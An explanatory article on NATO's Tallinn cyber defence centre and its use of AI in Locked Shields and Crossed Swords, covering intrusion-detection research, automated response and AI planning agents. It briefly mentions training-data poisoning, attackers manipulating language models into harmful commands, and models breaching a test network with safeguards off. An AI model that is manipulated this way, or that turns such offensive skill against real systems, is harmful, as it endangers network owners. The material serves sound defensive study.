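# The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence and AI in Cyber Operations

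## The centre in Tallinn and its role in NATO

The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn, Estonia, conducts research and training on cyber operations, meaning the use of computer networks to defend, spy on, disrupt or damage systems or data. Its staff come from armed forces, governments, universities and industry, and their work covers technology, strategy, operations and law. As of 2026, the centre has 39 member nations, some outside NATO. Tõnis Saar has been its director since summer 2025.

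According to the history in NATO CCDCOE's *Our mission & vision*, Estonia proposed a cyber defence centre in 2004, after joining the alliance, and NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Transformation approved the concept in 2006. People usually trace the centre to the cyberattacks on Estonia in the spring of 2007, which made the plan more urgent. Floods of junk traffic took government, bank and newspaper websites offline during a quarrel with Russia over a Soviet war memorial. On 14 May 2008 Germany, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Spain joined Estonia in founding the centre. That October the North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest political body, accredited it and gave it the status of an international military organisation.

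### Membership, money and the NATO label

The centre's members fund and staff it. NATO allies join as sponsoring nations, and each has one vote on the Steering Committee, which meets twice a year under an Estonian chair and approves the budget and programme of work. Countries outside the alliance join as contributing participants, who can take part in the committee but not vote. By late 2023 every ally was a sponsor, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Exercise Crossed Swords Tests Allied Cyber Operations* (2023). NATO has 32 allies, so seven of the centre's current 39 members are from outside the alliance. Ukraine is one of them. Ireland joined in 2019, and South Korea and Japan in 2022, according to doc.surf's *Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence*.

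A NATO "centre of excellence" is a specialist institute that one or more countries run and NATO accredits. NATO lists others for civil-military cooperation, in The Hague, and for climate change and security, in Montreal. Accreditation means that NATO accepts the institute as a source of expertise, but does not fund it directly. According to NATO's *Centres of Excellence*, a web page from 2013, the centres are outside the alliance's command structure, and Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that prepares its forces for future wars, coordinates their work.

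Since January 2018 the centre has been responsible for identifying and coordinating cyber defence training for all NATO bodies. It does not defend NATO networks or conduct operations on the alliance's behalf.

Findings in the centre's papers are primarily those of the people who wrote them, though the label makes the papers easy to mistake for NATO policy. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Cyberspace Operations* (2020), published in January, was approved by the member nations and counts as a NATO standard. NATO CCDCOE's *Cyber Commanders' Handbook* (2020), published that May, is a guide to much the same activity, but its editors describe it as "non-authoritative", and its legal notice states that the contents may not reflect the opinion of NATO or even of the centre.

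### Other bodies in the same field

The NATO Communications and Information Agency, often mentioned alongside the centre, builds, runs and defends the alliance's networks. If an intruder got into the email of a NATO headquarters, the agency's staff would have to get them out, while the centre might later write a paper on the case. The agency also teaches. According to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, NATO holds its more IT-specific cyber courses at the Communications and Information Academy in Oeiras, Portugal.

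CR14 is a foundation set up by Estonia's defence ministry. It runs a cyber range, a closed set of computers and networks on which people can launch attacks without affecting systems in real use. NATO CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026) lists CR14 among more than 100 industry partners. CR14 supplies infrastructure and know-how for Locked Shields, and the centre designs and directs the exercise.

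Allied Command Transformation leads Cyber Coalition, NATO's flagship cyber defence exercise. It is the exercise most likely to be mistaken for the centre's own work, because it takes place in Estonia and the centre helps with it. More than 1,300 people took part in 2025, according to NATO CCDCOE. In the 2026 edition, participants practised responding to attacks on systems in their own countries instead of defending invented states as before, according to a Financial Times story relayed by the Ukrainian site InternetUA in *НАТО провело в Естонії найбільші кібернавчання в історії Альянсу* (2026). This sets Cyber Coalition further apart from the centre's exercises, such as Locked Shields, in which teams still help a fictional ally, Berylia.

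### What the centre produces

The centre's research reports are its most varied products, ranging from short policy briefs, such as one in 2025 on cyber threats to ports, to book-length studies. Visiting researchers or officers on loan from a member nation often write them.

CyCon, the International Conference on Cyber Conflict, grew out of two conferences that the centre held in 2009, one on law and technology and the other on research into cyber conflict. It now brings officials, officers, engineers and academics to Tallinn every year, typically more than 600 of them as of 2021. Researchers answer a call for papers, and the centre publishes those that pass academic review as proceedings. Remarks made on panels do not go through this review and are the opinions of individual experts.

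In a live-fire exercise, the organisers run real attacks in real time against systems built for the exercise. The blue team defends those systems and the red team attacks them. Locked Shields, which the centre has organised since 2010, trains blue teams. It trained more than 4,000 people from 41 nations in 2026. Crossed Swords trains red teams, including people who later play the adversary in Locked Shields.

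The centre hosts the Tallinn Manual, a study by independent experts on how existing international law applies to cyber operations. The centre's website also promotes the Cyber Law Toolkit, an interactive resource on the same subject.

### How AI entered the programme

AI entered this work late and received little attention at first. The centre's staff wrote the 2020 *Handbook*, a practical guide for the officers who head national cyber commands, with contributors from eleven countries. It covers four kinds of operation: running and securing one's own systems, gathering intelligence, defence and offence. It discusses AI in a single paragraph near the end, under the heading "Future research".

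The contributors expected AI to play a larger part in both attack and defence, because people might be unable to keep up with "the scope and tempo of events in the digital domain". But they cautioned commanders against counting on it to relieve a shortage of staff. Useful applications take many skilled people to develop, they wrote, although that need might shrink with time. They had no trial or measurement to support the forecast or the warning, and did not claim to. The centre launched a second edition of the *Handbook* on 29 May 2025, during that year's CyCon.

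*Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in the Military* (Gray and Ertan, 2021) is a fuller treatment that surveys all 30 countries then in NATO. Maggie Gray was a research intern at the centre and a Stanford student, and Amy Ertan was a visiting researcher writing a doctorate on AI in warfare. They used public documents and unclassified interviews with NATO staff, and their information on the member states is from January 2021.

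Gray and Ertan found that 23 of the 30 allies had a national AI strategy, though most of these documents left out military uses or mentioned them only in passing. Only the United States and France had published a separate military strategy, and the Netherlands and Hungary were working on theirs. But 25 of the 30 armed forces already operated at least one system that they count as autonomous or AI-enabled.

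That last figure is less certain than it looks, because the two researchers relied on how manufacturers, governments and outside experts described each system and did not examine the technology themselves. The count also does not include secret programmes. Most of the systems counted were "first-wave" equipment, which follows rules that human experts wrote in advance. The researchers give as examples the Aegis and Patriot air defence systems, in service since the 1980s and 1990s. Machine learning, in which a system derives its behaviour from data, was still rare in NATO's forces.

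The survey also covers little about cyber operations, although a cyber defence centre produced it. Most of it is about vehicles, missiles and aircraft. It treats cyber defence as one use of data analysis. The example, given in a footnote, is Sharkseer, an American programme that scans incoming traffic for malware. Gray and Ertan list cybersecurity among the fields that AI would enter in the future.

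Their security background shows more in the pages on how AI systems fail. An adversary who can slip bad examples into a system's training data can change what it learns. In one experiment they cite, corrupting 3 per cent of the data raised the error rate from 12 to 23 per cent. They also discuss the 2003 Iraq war, when Patriot batteries in automatic mode shot down a British and an American jet. In the British case, the system had mistaken the aircraft for a missile, and the human operators authorised the shot. An army investigation later found a culture of "trusting the system without question" among Patriot crews. The case suggests that requiring human approval is not enough to make an autonomous system safe.

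Gray and Ertan doubted that NATO would drive its members' military AI, because the alliance decides by consensus and allies hesitate to share data that might reveal an advantage or a weakness. They thought NATO was better suited to hosting discussions and setting standards. NATO adopted an AI strategy in October 2021, after they had written most of their text. Its six principles of responsible use include lawfulness, reliability and human accountability.

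Gray and Ertan struggled with the word "autonomous", and the same problem recurs in cyber operations. Allied Command Transformation had distinguished automated functions, which apply fixed rules to fixed inputs and behave predictably, from autonomous ones, which can adapt to an unexpected situation. Gray and Ertan found that governments and suppliers repeatedly blurred this distinction and also conflated autonomy with AI.

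An autonomous cyber capability is software that selects and carries out actions on a computer network without a human approving each one. An example is a program that detects an intruder, chooses which machines to cut off and disconnects them on its own. An AI agent is an AI model that uses a set of tools to pursue a goal it has been given, taking many steps with little or no human input. An agent operating on a network is an autonomous cyber capability unless it has to wait for an operator's approval before every action. Autonomous cyber capabilities do not have to contain an AI model.

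In the same year, the centre published a book on autonomous cyber capabilities under international law. By 2025 AI featured across the programme. CyCon that year had a panel on AI in armed conflict and international law, and Dall and Hladky (2025), in *Exercise Crossed Swords*, presented experiments with AI as part of the exercise they were directing. In 2026 the centre credited its industry partners with helping to bring AI into key parts of Locked Shields.

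AI in armed conflict was a major theme of CyCon 2026, the conference's eighteenth edition. Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, describes the meeting in *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026), an essay for the Lieber Institute, a research institute at the US military academy at West Point. He argues that AI may change cyber conflict more than other kinds of fighting, because cyber operations are entirely digital and avoid much of the difficulty of integrating AI with the sensors and moving parts of a drone or tank. Liivoja offers this as a hypothesis and cites no measurements.

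Liivoja also points out that armed forces which adopt AI give their opponents something new to attack. Decision-support software, sensors and weapons that depend on AI have weaknesses that cyber operations, some of them using AI, can exploit. The panels repeatedly discussed how much room for human judgement remains when systems act quickly and nobody can see how they reach their outputs. According to Liivoja, participants in several discussions in Tallinn acknowledged that AI may create new confusion for commanders, although enthusiasts say it will help them through the fog of war.

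## AI in cyber defence: detection research and the Locked Shields exercise

Most published measurements of AI in the centre's defensive work come from recordings of one exercise, Locked Shields, so the way the exercise runs affects what they can show.

### How Locked Shields works

In the scenario, a hostile state called Crimsonia attacks Berylia, and each blue team plays a rapid-reaction unit sent to help. The teams work from their own countries on a closed network called the gamenet.

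A blue team takes over more than 140 physical and virtual machines that it did not build, including ordinary office IT, industrial control systems and 5G equipment, according to *Next Steps in Cyber Blue Team Automation* (Dijk, Melella and colleagues, 2025). Some already have weaknesses, such as insecure settings or backdoors that the red team has planted. The blue team hardens what it can before the attacks start. It then watches for intrusions and responds to them, reports what it has seen, and restores broken systems from backups or with the organisers' help.

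The red team consists of professional hackers and penetration testers, who break into systems to test their security. They deface websites, steal data, knock services offline and take control of machines. Other participants play the network's everyday users, so the attacks are mixed in with normal traffic. In 2026 the blue teams faced about 8,000 attacks over two days, according to NATO CCDCOE, on targets such as power grids, satellite systems, battle management systems and an election system, which was new that year.

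Blue teams score points for withstanding attacks, reporting incidents and keeping services available. The availability score stops a team from winning by switching everything off, but teams have found other ways to exploit the rules. Maeng and Pihelgas (2023), in *Request for a Surveillance Tower*, describe such "evasive tactics" at Locked Shields and one other exercise. For example, a team can accept connections only from approved addresses, or impose security rules so strict that a real office could hardly work under them. These tactics make the training worse and the recorded networks somewhat different from those people use every day.

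Besides technical defence, teams work on questions of international law, communicate with the media, examine digital evidence and practise decision-making at national level. They have to write situation reports while the attacks continue. *Locked Shields 2026* (Kovacs, 2026) lists disinformation and political pressure among the things they must cope with.

Locked Shields grew from 60 participants from four nations at the first exercise in 2010 to more than 4,000 from 41 nations in 2026. The 2026 participants formed 16 multinational teams, some of which combined countries far apart. For example, a joint team from Latvia and Singapore was among the three highest-scoring.

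### The recordings as research data

Training software to recognise intruders requires examples, which are hard to get. Organisations rarely share traffic from real break-ins, and often nobody can establish afterwards which connections belonged to the attacker. At Locked Shields the red team reports its own activity, and researchers can use those reports to label the recorded traffic.

Klein, van der Mei and colleagues used a partly labelled recording from 2017. Their models picked out 500 anomalies, 50 of which were previously unknown intrusions. A cybersecurity expert analysed the results, which makes them stronger evidence than a score against incomplete labels would be.

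A series of papers at CyCon, the centre's annual conference, described ways to detect command-and-control traffic, the messages between an attacker and the machines already compromised. An infected machine typically contacts the attacker's server at intervals to ask for instructions. Encryption hides the content of these messages, so traditional detectors, which search the content for known signatures, have little to search. The researchers instead used flows, which are summaries of individual connections between two machines, with features such as the number of packets, their size and the time between them.

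Much of this work comes from researchers at the Cyber-Defence Campus of armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency, rather than from the centre's own staff. Their first method, presented at CyCon in 2019, used the 20 most informative of 80 features. They reported 99 per cent accuracy and more than 90 per cent recall. Switzerland's blue team used the method at Locked Shields that year.

### What a detection score means

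Recall is the share of malicious connections that a detector finds. Precision is the share of its alerts that are correct. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall and terrible precision, so researchers often combine the two in an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score runs from 0 to 1, and it is high only if precision and recall are both high.

Precision also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that 1,000 of the 1,000,000 connections on a network are malicious, and that a detector has a recall of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It flags 900 of the malicious connections, but it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only about 8 per cent of its alerts are correct.

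On a network where one connection in ten is malicious, the same detector finds 90,000 malicious connections in a million and raises 9,000 false alarms, so about 91 per cent of its alerts are correct. Its F1 score is 0.90 on this network and 0.15 on the first.

Several Locked Shields recordings resemble the second network. Nearly 11 per cent of the 2017 flows and about 10 per cent of the 2023 flows were malicious. In a master's thesis at Tallinn University of Technology, *Comparative Analysis of Deep Learning and Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, Leoste (2025) calls that share unusually high compared with a typical company network. A detector with an excellent F1 score on the exercise data could therefore still produce an unmanageable number of false alarms in an ordinary office.

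### Networks that the models had not seen

Incident response teams often have to search for intruders on networks that are new to them. Gehri, Meier and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Generalizing Machine Learning Models to Detect Command and Control Attack Traffic*, tested whether a model trained on data from one exercise would work at another. They had recordings of about 190 million network flows, from one country's blue team in 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2021 and a second country's in 2021. They labelled a flow as malicious if it went to or from the address of a malicious machine listed in the red team's reports.

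Their model was a random forest, which combines the verdicts of many decision trees, in this case 128. Each tree puts a flow through a series of yes-or-no tests on its features. Gehri and colleagues started from the features in the 2019 method and trained a separate model on each of Country A's recordings. They used samples of seven million flows and kept the malicious share as close to 10 per cent as the data allowed. Then they tested every model on all five recordings, with these F1 scores:

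| Trained on | Tested on A, 2017 | A, 2018 | A, 2019 | A, 2021 | B, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 2017 | 0.993 | 0.966 | 0.007 | 0.856 | 0.215 |
| A, 2018 | 0.945 | 0.993 | 0.060 | 0.806 | 0.167 |
| A, 2019 | 0.743 | 0.928 | 0.791 | 0.351 | 0.000 |
| A, 2021 | 0.952 | 0.918 | 0.038 | 0.986 | 0.158 |

Most of the models performed very well on data from the year they were trained on, and the 2017 and 2018 models performed well on each other's data. None of the models performed well on Country B's network. The 2019 recording was a problem throughout, probably in part because only about 4,000 of its 63 million flows were malicious.

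The models seem to have relied mainly on packet length, since nearly all the most informative features concerned it. In spot checks of the 2018 traffic, the researchers found what looked like infected machines contacting the attackers' server every few seconds. The server usually sent back a 277-byte packet, perhaps its standard reply when it had no new commands. A model can get a very high score by learning to recognise that packet, but this won't help much against a server that replies differently.

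Gehri and colleagues tried to make the models more general by training on a mixture of all four recordings from Country A and leaving out the features that depend directly on timing, which change with a network's speed and load. The best version scored about 0.99 for 2017, 2018 and 2021, and 0.64 for 2019, but it had trained on data from all those years. On Country B, the only test on a new network, it scored 0.185, with a precision of 0.49 and a recall of 0.11, so it missed almost nine in ten malicious flows. Country B's malicious traffic looked different from Country A's. Many of the flows contained no data in the return direction, and in the others the packets were far larger than anything in Country A's recordings. The rarity of attacks can't explain the low recall, because recall does not depend on how common attacks are.

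The results were much better when the researchers counted machines instead of flows. They treated a machine as infected if the model flagged at least one of its flows. On Country B's network, this method found about 33 of the 39 infected machines, with 119 false alarms among 3,185 healthy ones. An analyst would have had to check about 150 machines to find the 33, which is tedious but feasible. The researchers suspect that the first contact with the attackers' server looked similar in both countries, even though the later traffic did not.

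This is the most encouraging result in the paper, though it comes from only one unfamiliar network, which was part of the same exercise. The rule did less well on Country A's recordings, where it found 19 of 47 infected machines in 2017 and 15 of 22 in 2021. It worked best on machines in frequent contact with the attackers, finding over 90 per cent of those with more than 100 malicious flows.

### Newer recordings and the same difficulty

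Those five recordings were not public. In 2024 a group that included researchers from the centre released a public recording of the 2023 Partners' Run, the rehearsal before the main exercise. It contains about 16 million flows. In *LSPR23*, Dijk, Halisdemir, Melella and colleagues (2024) repeated the 2019 Swiss experiment on the new data and got an F1 score of 0.997, compared with 0.984 in the original. This confirmed that the method works when training and test data come from the same event. Suricata, a widely used signature-based detector, scored only 0.53 on the recording.

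A second public dataset, *Locked Shields Partners Run 24 (LSPR24)* (2025), contains 20 million flows from the following year's rehearsal. Leoste used both datasets to repeat the test across years. He trained a random forest and a neural network on the 2023 data, and both scored above 0.99 on flows from that year. On the 2024 data, both scores fell to 0.18. The random forest found 12 per cent of the malicious flows, and 39 per cent of its alerts were correct. The neural network found 35 per cent, but only about one in eight of its alerts was correct.

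Attacks were rarer in 2024, at under 3 per cent of flows, and this alone would have lowered precision. The low recall means that the models also failed to recognise the new attacks.

Leoste's results complicate the advice to leave out timing. When he removed the features for the gaps between packets, both models got worse, and the random forest found just 4,980 of 420,419 malicious flows. It still classified 97 per cent of all flows correctly because nearly all of them were harmless, which is why a detector's accuracy is close to meaningless on its own. Gehri and colleagues had seen a small improvement on Country B's network without timing features. Two experiments on different data don't settle which features are best, but both show that a model that is nearly perfect at one exercise can miss most of the attacks at another.

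Leoste recommends training the models on several years of data, asking human experts about uncertain alerts, and monitoring for signs that traffic has drifted from the training data. He would first use the models alongside signature-based detectors, and rely on them more heavily only after they had proved accurate in real use.

### Automating the response

After detecting an intruder, defenders have to work out what happened, contain the damage and repair the systems. *Automated/Autonomous Incident Response*, a report by centre researchers Vasileios Anastopoulos and Davide Giovannelli, examines how far machines could take over this work. Its introduction, reproduced in ComplexDiscovery's *Automating Incident Response*, starts from surveys suggesting that people can no longer keep up with the speed, scale and sophistication of automated attacks.

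Anastopoulos and Giovannelli see a use for AI in identifying, investigating and remedying threats. It could, for example, detect anomalies or quickly deal with vulnerabilities and faulty settings, which would give security staff more time for the work they consider important. They point out that companies already sell products that investigate incidents and block attacks in progress without waiting for a person. In their view, autonomy already exists in cyberspace, while the debate about autonomous physical weapons is largely about systems not quite in operation.

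The case for speed is plausible, but it rests on surveys and on benefits that organisations report from their own use of AI, which are weaker evidence than a trial in which some teams have the tools and others don't. One study cited in the introduction warns that AI could make clashes between states more aggressive and destabilising. But another predicts that attackers will use AI less than people fear, because of its flaws and limitations, unless it offers them something unique.

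Dijk and colleagues, one of whom works at the centre, go into more detail about which tasks to automate. They build on a 2021 design for a blue team with no human members. In this design, sensors collect network traffic, logs and requests from users in a database. An AI component interprets the data, and control software decides when to act, for example by changing a firewall rule or restarting a machine. The designers did not foresee large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Dijk and colleagues consider where these could now fit in:

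- Before the attacks start, a model could look for vulnerabilities and faulty settings and propose repairs.
- During the attacks, it could analyse logs and traffic, answer users' requests for help, and turn general instructions into commands for particular machines.
- Afterwards, it could write incident reports, identify which systems to restore first and help to reverse failed changes.

They would begin with requests for help, reports, faulty settings and combining data from several sources, where they expect the greatest advantage over existing tools. They base these estimates on a review of other people's research and did not test an automated team.

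Dijk and colleagues' main reservation about full automation is that language models sometimes make things up, and nobody would be there to notice before the system acts on the mistake. An attacker might also manipulate a model into issuing harmful commands. Sending logs to an outside AI provider can expose sensitive information, which is a reason to run models locally. They also want a test environment in which researchers can repeat the same attacks many times, because Locked Shields takes place only once a year.

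### AI at Locked Shields in 2026

By 2026 researchers were testing AI agents during the live exercise. The Partners' Run that March had 16 blue teams from universities, companies and defence organisations, and about 6,000 attacks. Participants included a joint AI research team from armasuisse, the centre and the Netherlands Defence Academy. Mauno Pihelgas, who worked with that team and co-wrote the papers on evasive tactics and blue-team automation, gave a first-hand account of the event, though it appeared on the website of a vendor, Dynatrace, which sells monitoring and security software.

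According to Pihelgas, the team explored how agents could sort large numbers of alerts, add context to them, and pick out the incidents most likely to interrupt services. In one experiment he describes, several machines had the same vulnerability, and the agent on each machine found it independently, at a slightly different stage. He writes that detection across the network could have been much faster if the agents had shared their findings. He expects the next step to be groups of specialised agents, where one might detect attacks, another analyse logs, and a third advise on repairs.

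The observation about the duplicated work is specific and useful, but Pihelgas gives no detection rates, response times or comparison with human defenders. His account establishes that people tried agents under realistic pressure, but it offers only his impression of how much the agents helped.

When the main exercise ended in April, the centre's director, Tõnis Saar, stressed the need to turn its lessons into real-world readiness as AI changes both attack and defence, according to Kovacs. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise* that a representative of the centre, speaking to the defence intelligence publisher Janes, called large language models a "massive force multiplier" for both sides, one that had not existed in its current form even a year earlier.

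The representative was well placed to notice such a change, but the remark is an impression rather than a measurement. The scores can't confirm it either, because teams differ in skill and in many other ways besides their use of AI. A fair test would give equally skilled teams the same systems and the same attacks, with AI tools for only some of them. The repeatable environment that Dijk and colleagues proposed would make such a test possible.

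## AI in offensive operations: the Crossed Swords exercise

Crossed Swords began as training for the red team at Locked Shields. It is now mainly for people who command cyber operations, and the centre has used the two most recent editions to experiment with AI.

### From red teams to headquarters

The January 2019 edition was the largest until then, with more than 100 participants from 21 countries, according to *UGVs join Crossed Swords cyber exercise* (Cowan, 2019). The centre held it ahead of Locked Shields to train penetration testers and other specialists for the red team. The organisers included unmanned ground vehicles and a cyber command element for the first time.

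Command has since become central to the exercise. In their slides on the 2025 edition, Dall and Hladky describe two groups of trainees: commanders and their staff, who plan and coordinate operations, and the technical specialists who carry them out. The commanders work in cyber headquarters, where they direct offensive and defensive operations, take legal advice, and coordinate with special forces and with information operations, which aim to influence what people believe.

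Unlike Locked Shields, Crossed Swords focuses mainly on offence, though it includes some defence, according to mnemonic, a Norwegian security company that first took part in 2025. The exercise is far smaller than Locked Shields, with about 240 participants that year.

The centre's director, Tõnis Saar, argued for training attackers when the 2025 exercise opened. He said complex operations and hybrid tactics had become normal, so "we need to adopt a wartime mentality, including strong offensive cyber capabilities" (*Cyber exercise Crossed Swords starts in Tallinn*, Estonian World, 2025). Saar did not explain how offensive capabilities would make allies safer. They might deter an adversary or disrupt an attack in progress, but they don't repair weak systems at home, and he gave no evidence in the statement on how well deterrence works in cyberspace.

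The 2025 edition had two headquarters, each representing a fictional nation. The Estonian Cyber Command led one, and NATO's Cyber Operations Centre and Cyber Security Centre led the other. Some offensive units were under military command, and others played volunteers. The directors wanted to test rules for working with volunteers like those in the "IT Army", the civilian hackers Ukraine called on in 2022. They also tried out a digital version of the Red Cross emblem.

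Private companies took part in planning the response for the first time. According to mnemonic, firms from critical infrastructure sectors formed a task force that helped the military planners understand privately owned networks and the threats to them. This understanding matters for offence as well as defence, because an operation can affect a power or telecoms company that the headquarters doesn't control.

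### Language models in the planning, 2025

Dall and Hladky experimented with using AI for the paperwork involved in planning. Before a headquarters can act, its staff have to read the scenario, descriptions of the countries involved, the situation at the start, and NATO's doctrine and planning procedures, then turn this large amount of material into a plan. The trainees first planned without AI and then with it.

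The organisers ran openly available language models on their own server, which had limited computing power. They gave the models the exercise documents, NATO's cyberspace doctrine and the first four phases of NATO's planning directive, which lead from early awareness of a crisis to a finished plan. They also supplied templates that staff use to sort information about a country under headings such as politics, infrastructure and population. Everything in the exercise was unclassified.

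The system used retrieval-augmented generation, which lets a model draw on documents outside its training data. Software divides the documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a planner asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and gives them to the model, which uses them to write an answer.

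The slides include an example prompt and an example result, with the directors' comments on each. The directors found that a planner had to know the subject, the documents and the procedures to write a good prompt, but could then keep asking questions about the same material. Work that would have taken "multiple hours to compile" was ready in seconds, but an expert had to check the result for errors and gaps.

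Both kinds of mistake follow from the way the system works. If the search misses an important passage, the answer will have a gap, and the reader cannot tell from the fluent text that anything is missing. The model can also misread the passages the search does find.

The claim that AI can draft in seconds what takes people hours to compile is believable, since language models do produce summaries that quickly, but it leaves out the time an expert then spends checking the draft. The trainees also planned first without AI and then with it, so they knew the scenario better the second time and would probably have been faster anyway. A fairer design would have had half of them start with the AI. Dall and Hladky call their work "initial experimentation" and give no timings, error counts or ratings of the plans.

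They hoped to find out which parts of the planning a machine could take over, so that a headquarters could move faster through the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A person would still make the decisions. They also expected expert knowledge to pass gradually to AI agents, while people would increasingly need to ask the right questions and judge the answers. Those expectations are hard to reconcile, because planners learn to spot a bad plan partly by writing plans themselves. An officer who has always had a machine compile plans may be a poor judge of its work.

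Outside the planning staff, Maryland National Guard members in Estonian-led teams also worked with "AI-driven cyber tools", according to *Maryland National Guard participates in Crossed Swords 25 with Estonian partners* (Hoover, 2025). One of their officers, Lieutenant Colonel Bob DeLuca, thought the mix of strategic decisions, AI-assisted action and contact with infrastructure owners made the exercise feel like a real national defence operation. He said it allowed his unit to "measurably improve", but the article contains no measurements and does not describe the tools.

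### AI agents in 2026

The next edition ran from 2 to 6 November 2026, with more than 250 participants from over 40 countries, according to *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill* (Teige, 2026). It was only slightly larger than the 2025 edition, in which a model answered planners' questions. This time, the organisers had participants build AI agents, use them in cyber operations and evaluate them.

They did this with Daybreak, a programme through which OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, gives vetted defenders access to its models for authorised security work, including reviewing software, investigating suspicious activity, confirming vulnerabilities and testing fixes. The agent training was new to the exercise. Participants worked alongside the agents, and the instruction emphasised human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks*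 (2026), which summarises an OpenAI post of 17 November.

OpenAI presents Daybreak as a programme for defenders, but Kovacs (2026), in *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*, describes its use at Crossed Swords as part of training in offensive operations. The two descriptions are compatible because penetration testers look for the same weaknesses as intruders, but with permission, which everyone in an exercise has. This overlap means a company can't make a model useful to defenders without also making it useful for attack, so it matters a great deal whom the company admits to the programme.

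"Human oversight" can mean that an operator approves every action before the agent takes it, or that the operator sets a goal, watches the agent work and steps in when something looks wrong. Approving every action gives up much of the agent's speed, while stepping in only when needed relies on the operator noticing a mistake in time. The public accounts do not specify which arrangement the participants practised.

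They also don't include performance results, such as how often the agents succeeded, how long they took, how often people had to correct them, or whether teams with agents did better than teams without. The participants did evaluate their agents, so some of this information may exist. OpenAI's post is also a supplier's account of its own product, and *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the company helped with the training. The post is good evidence that the training took place, but it does little to show that the agents were useful.

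### OpenAI's work for NATO's own networks

OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* also announces a separate and much larger arrangement, in which the company works with the NATO Communications and Information Agency to give NATO's core institutions access to its cybersecurity models. This arrangement is for the everyday defence of real systems. The centre in Tallinn does not run it, and its figures are not results from Crossed Swords.

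The best-known of those figures is NATO's use of up to 300 billion tokens in a month. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, and the total includes both the models' input and their output. An agent may reread the same files at every step, so the count can grow quickly without a matching increase in useful work. It also does not measure how many intrusions the models helped to find. The agency seems to regard the numbers as a guide to cost. Its general manager, Dylan Browne, said that learning about usage would help it to "evaluate competing solutions" and decide what to buy, according to *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026).

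Better evidence comes from European agencies outside NATO's structure. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and CERT-EU, which handles security incidents for EU institutions, used several AI models to examine 27 software projects. The software's maintainers assessed 88 of the potential problems and confirmed 95 per cent of them. That is high precision, but nobody knows how many flaws the models missed. EconoTimes notes that the figure covers all the models together and that OpenAI gave no separate figure for its own. Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026) adds that the review examined source code, not applications in use.

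CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber incident response team, used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment. Researchers directed the search and tested the findings on real devices. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they blocked the attacks it had seen. People can check the benefit of this work directly, which is not yet possible for anything the agents did at Crossed Swords.

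### A planning agent against human experts

Sarjakivi and Moilanen, two researchers at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland, came closest to measuring what Dall and Hladky tried in 2025. In *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning*, they had AI agents write plans for a defensive operation, using the scenario and orders that 17 blue teams received at Locked Shields 2025. Finland's defence ministry supported the work.

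The researchers built five agents, each with more help than the last. The first had a simple prompt and the second a more careful one. The third could also search a store of documents, much like the system at Crossed Swords. For the fourth, they selected the most relevant background by hand and put it in the agent's instructions. The fifth had all of this and revised its plan on the advice of a separate wargaming tool.

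The researchers ran each agent on three models: OpenAI's GPT-5 and two downloadable models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. They ran each combination of agent and model three times and kept the most complete and coherent answer, which left 15 plans. Three experts who had led their own countries' blue teams scored each plan out of ten and judged whether it was executable, protected the right things, and assigned people sensibly.

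The fourth agent did best, scoring 7 out of 10 for the plan as a whole and 80 per cent for executability. When it ran on GPT-5, the experts gave its choice of what to defend a perfect score. All the other agents invented some of the systems they were supposed to protect or left others out. The extra help made the fifth agent worse. It started from the fourth agent's answer, but its own answer focused on technical details, some of them made up, and no longer listed all the systems to defend. Sarjakivi and Moilanen suspect that it had too much material to process.

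The agents were poor at deciding how many people a team needed. On average they proposed teams 85 per cent smaller than the real ones, which would have cut a blue team of 200 to 30. The researchers think the models may have learned from old accounts of Locked Shields, whose teams have grown more than tenfold in a decade. The real teams weren't necessarily the right size either, since the high-performing ones had 23 per cent fewer members than average, but that difference is much smaller than 85 per cent. The agents also tended to propose flat organisations, while over four-fifths of the real teams had a layer of leaders between the commander and the squads.

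These scores support the warning from Crossed Swords that an expert has to check the output. They give weaker support to the claim that AI speeds up planning, which Sarjakivi and Moilanen also make, because their study reports no planning times. The experts didn't score any human plans, so it is unclear whether a typical one would have scored 6 or 9. The teams' own plans weren't available, and the researchers had to reconstruct the main decisions from reports written after the exercise. The agents' output also varied a great deal between runs, and keeping the best of three answers raised their scores.

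The study is about defence, and its models date from 2025. Later models have shown far greater technical skill in offence. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The models' safeguards were off, there were no active defenders, and a setup error had given the models extra starting access.

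Breaking into a network and planning a campaign are different tasks, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly. Crossed Swords involves both, along with defenders who search for intruders. It would be a good test of how well agents perform against active opposition, if the organisers recorded and published what happened.

### Whether to depend on American models

In 2025 the centre used models on its own server, and in 2026 it used an American company's programme. European governments face a similar choice, with more at stake. The International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS), a think tank in Tallinn, argues in *Europeanising NATO* (2026) that European allies must be able to use AI in defence, especially advanced models, without the United States.

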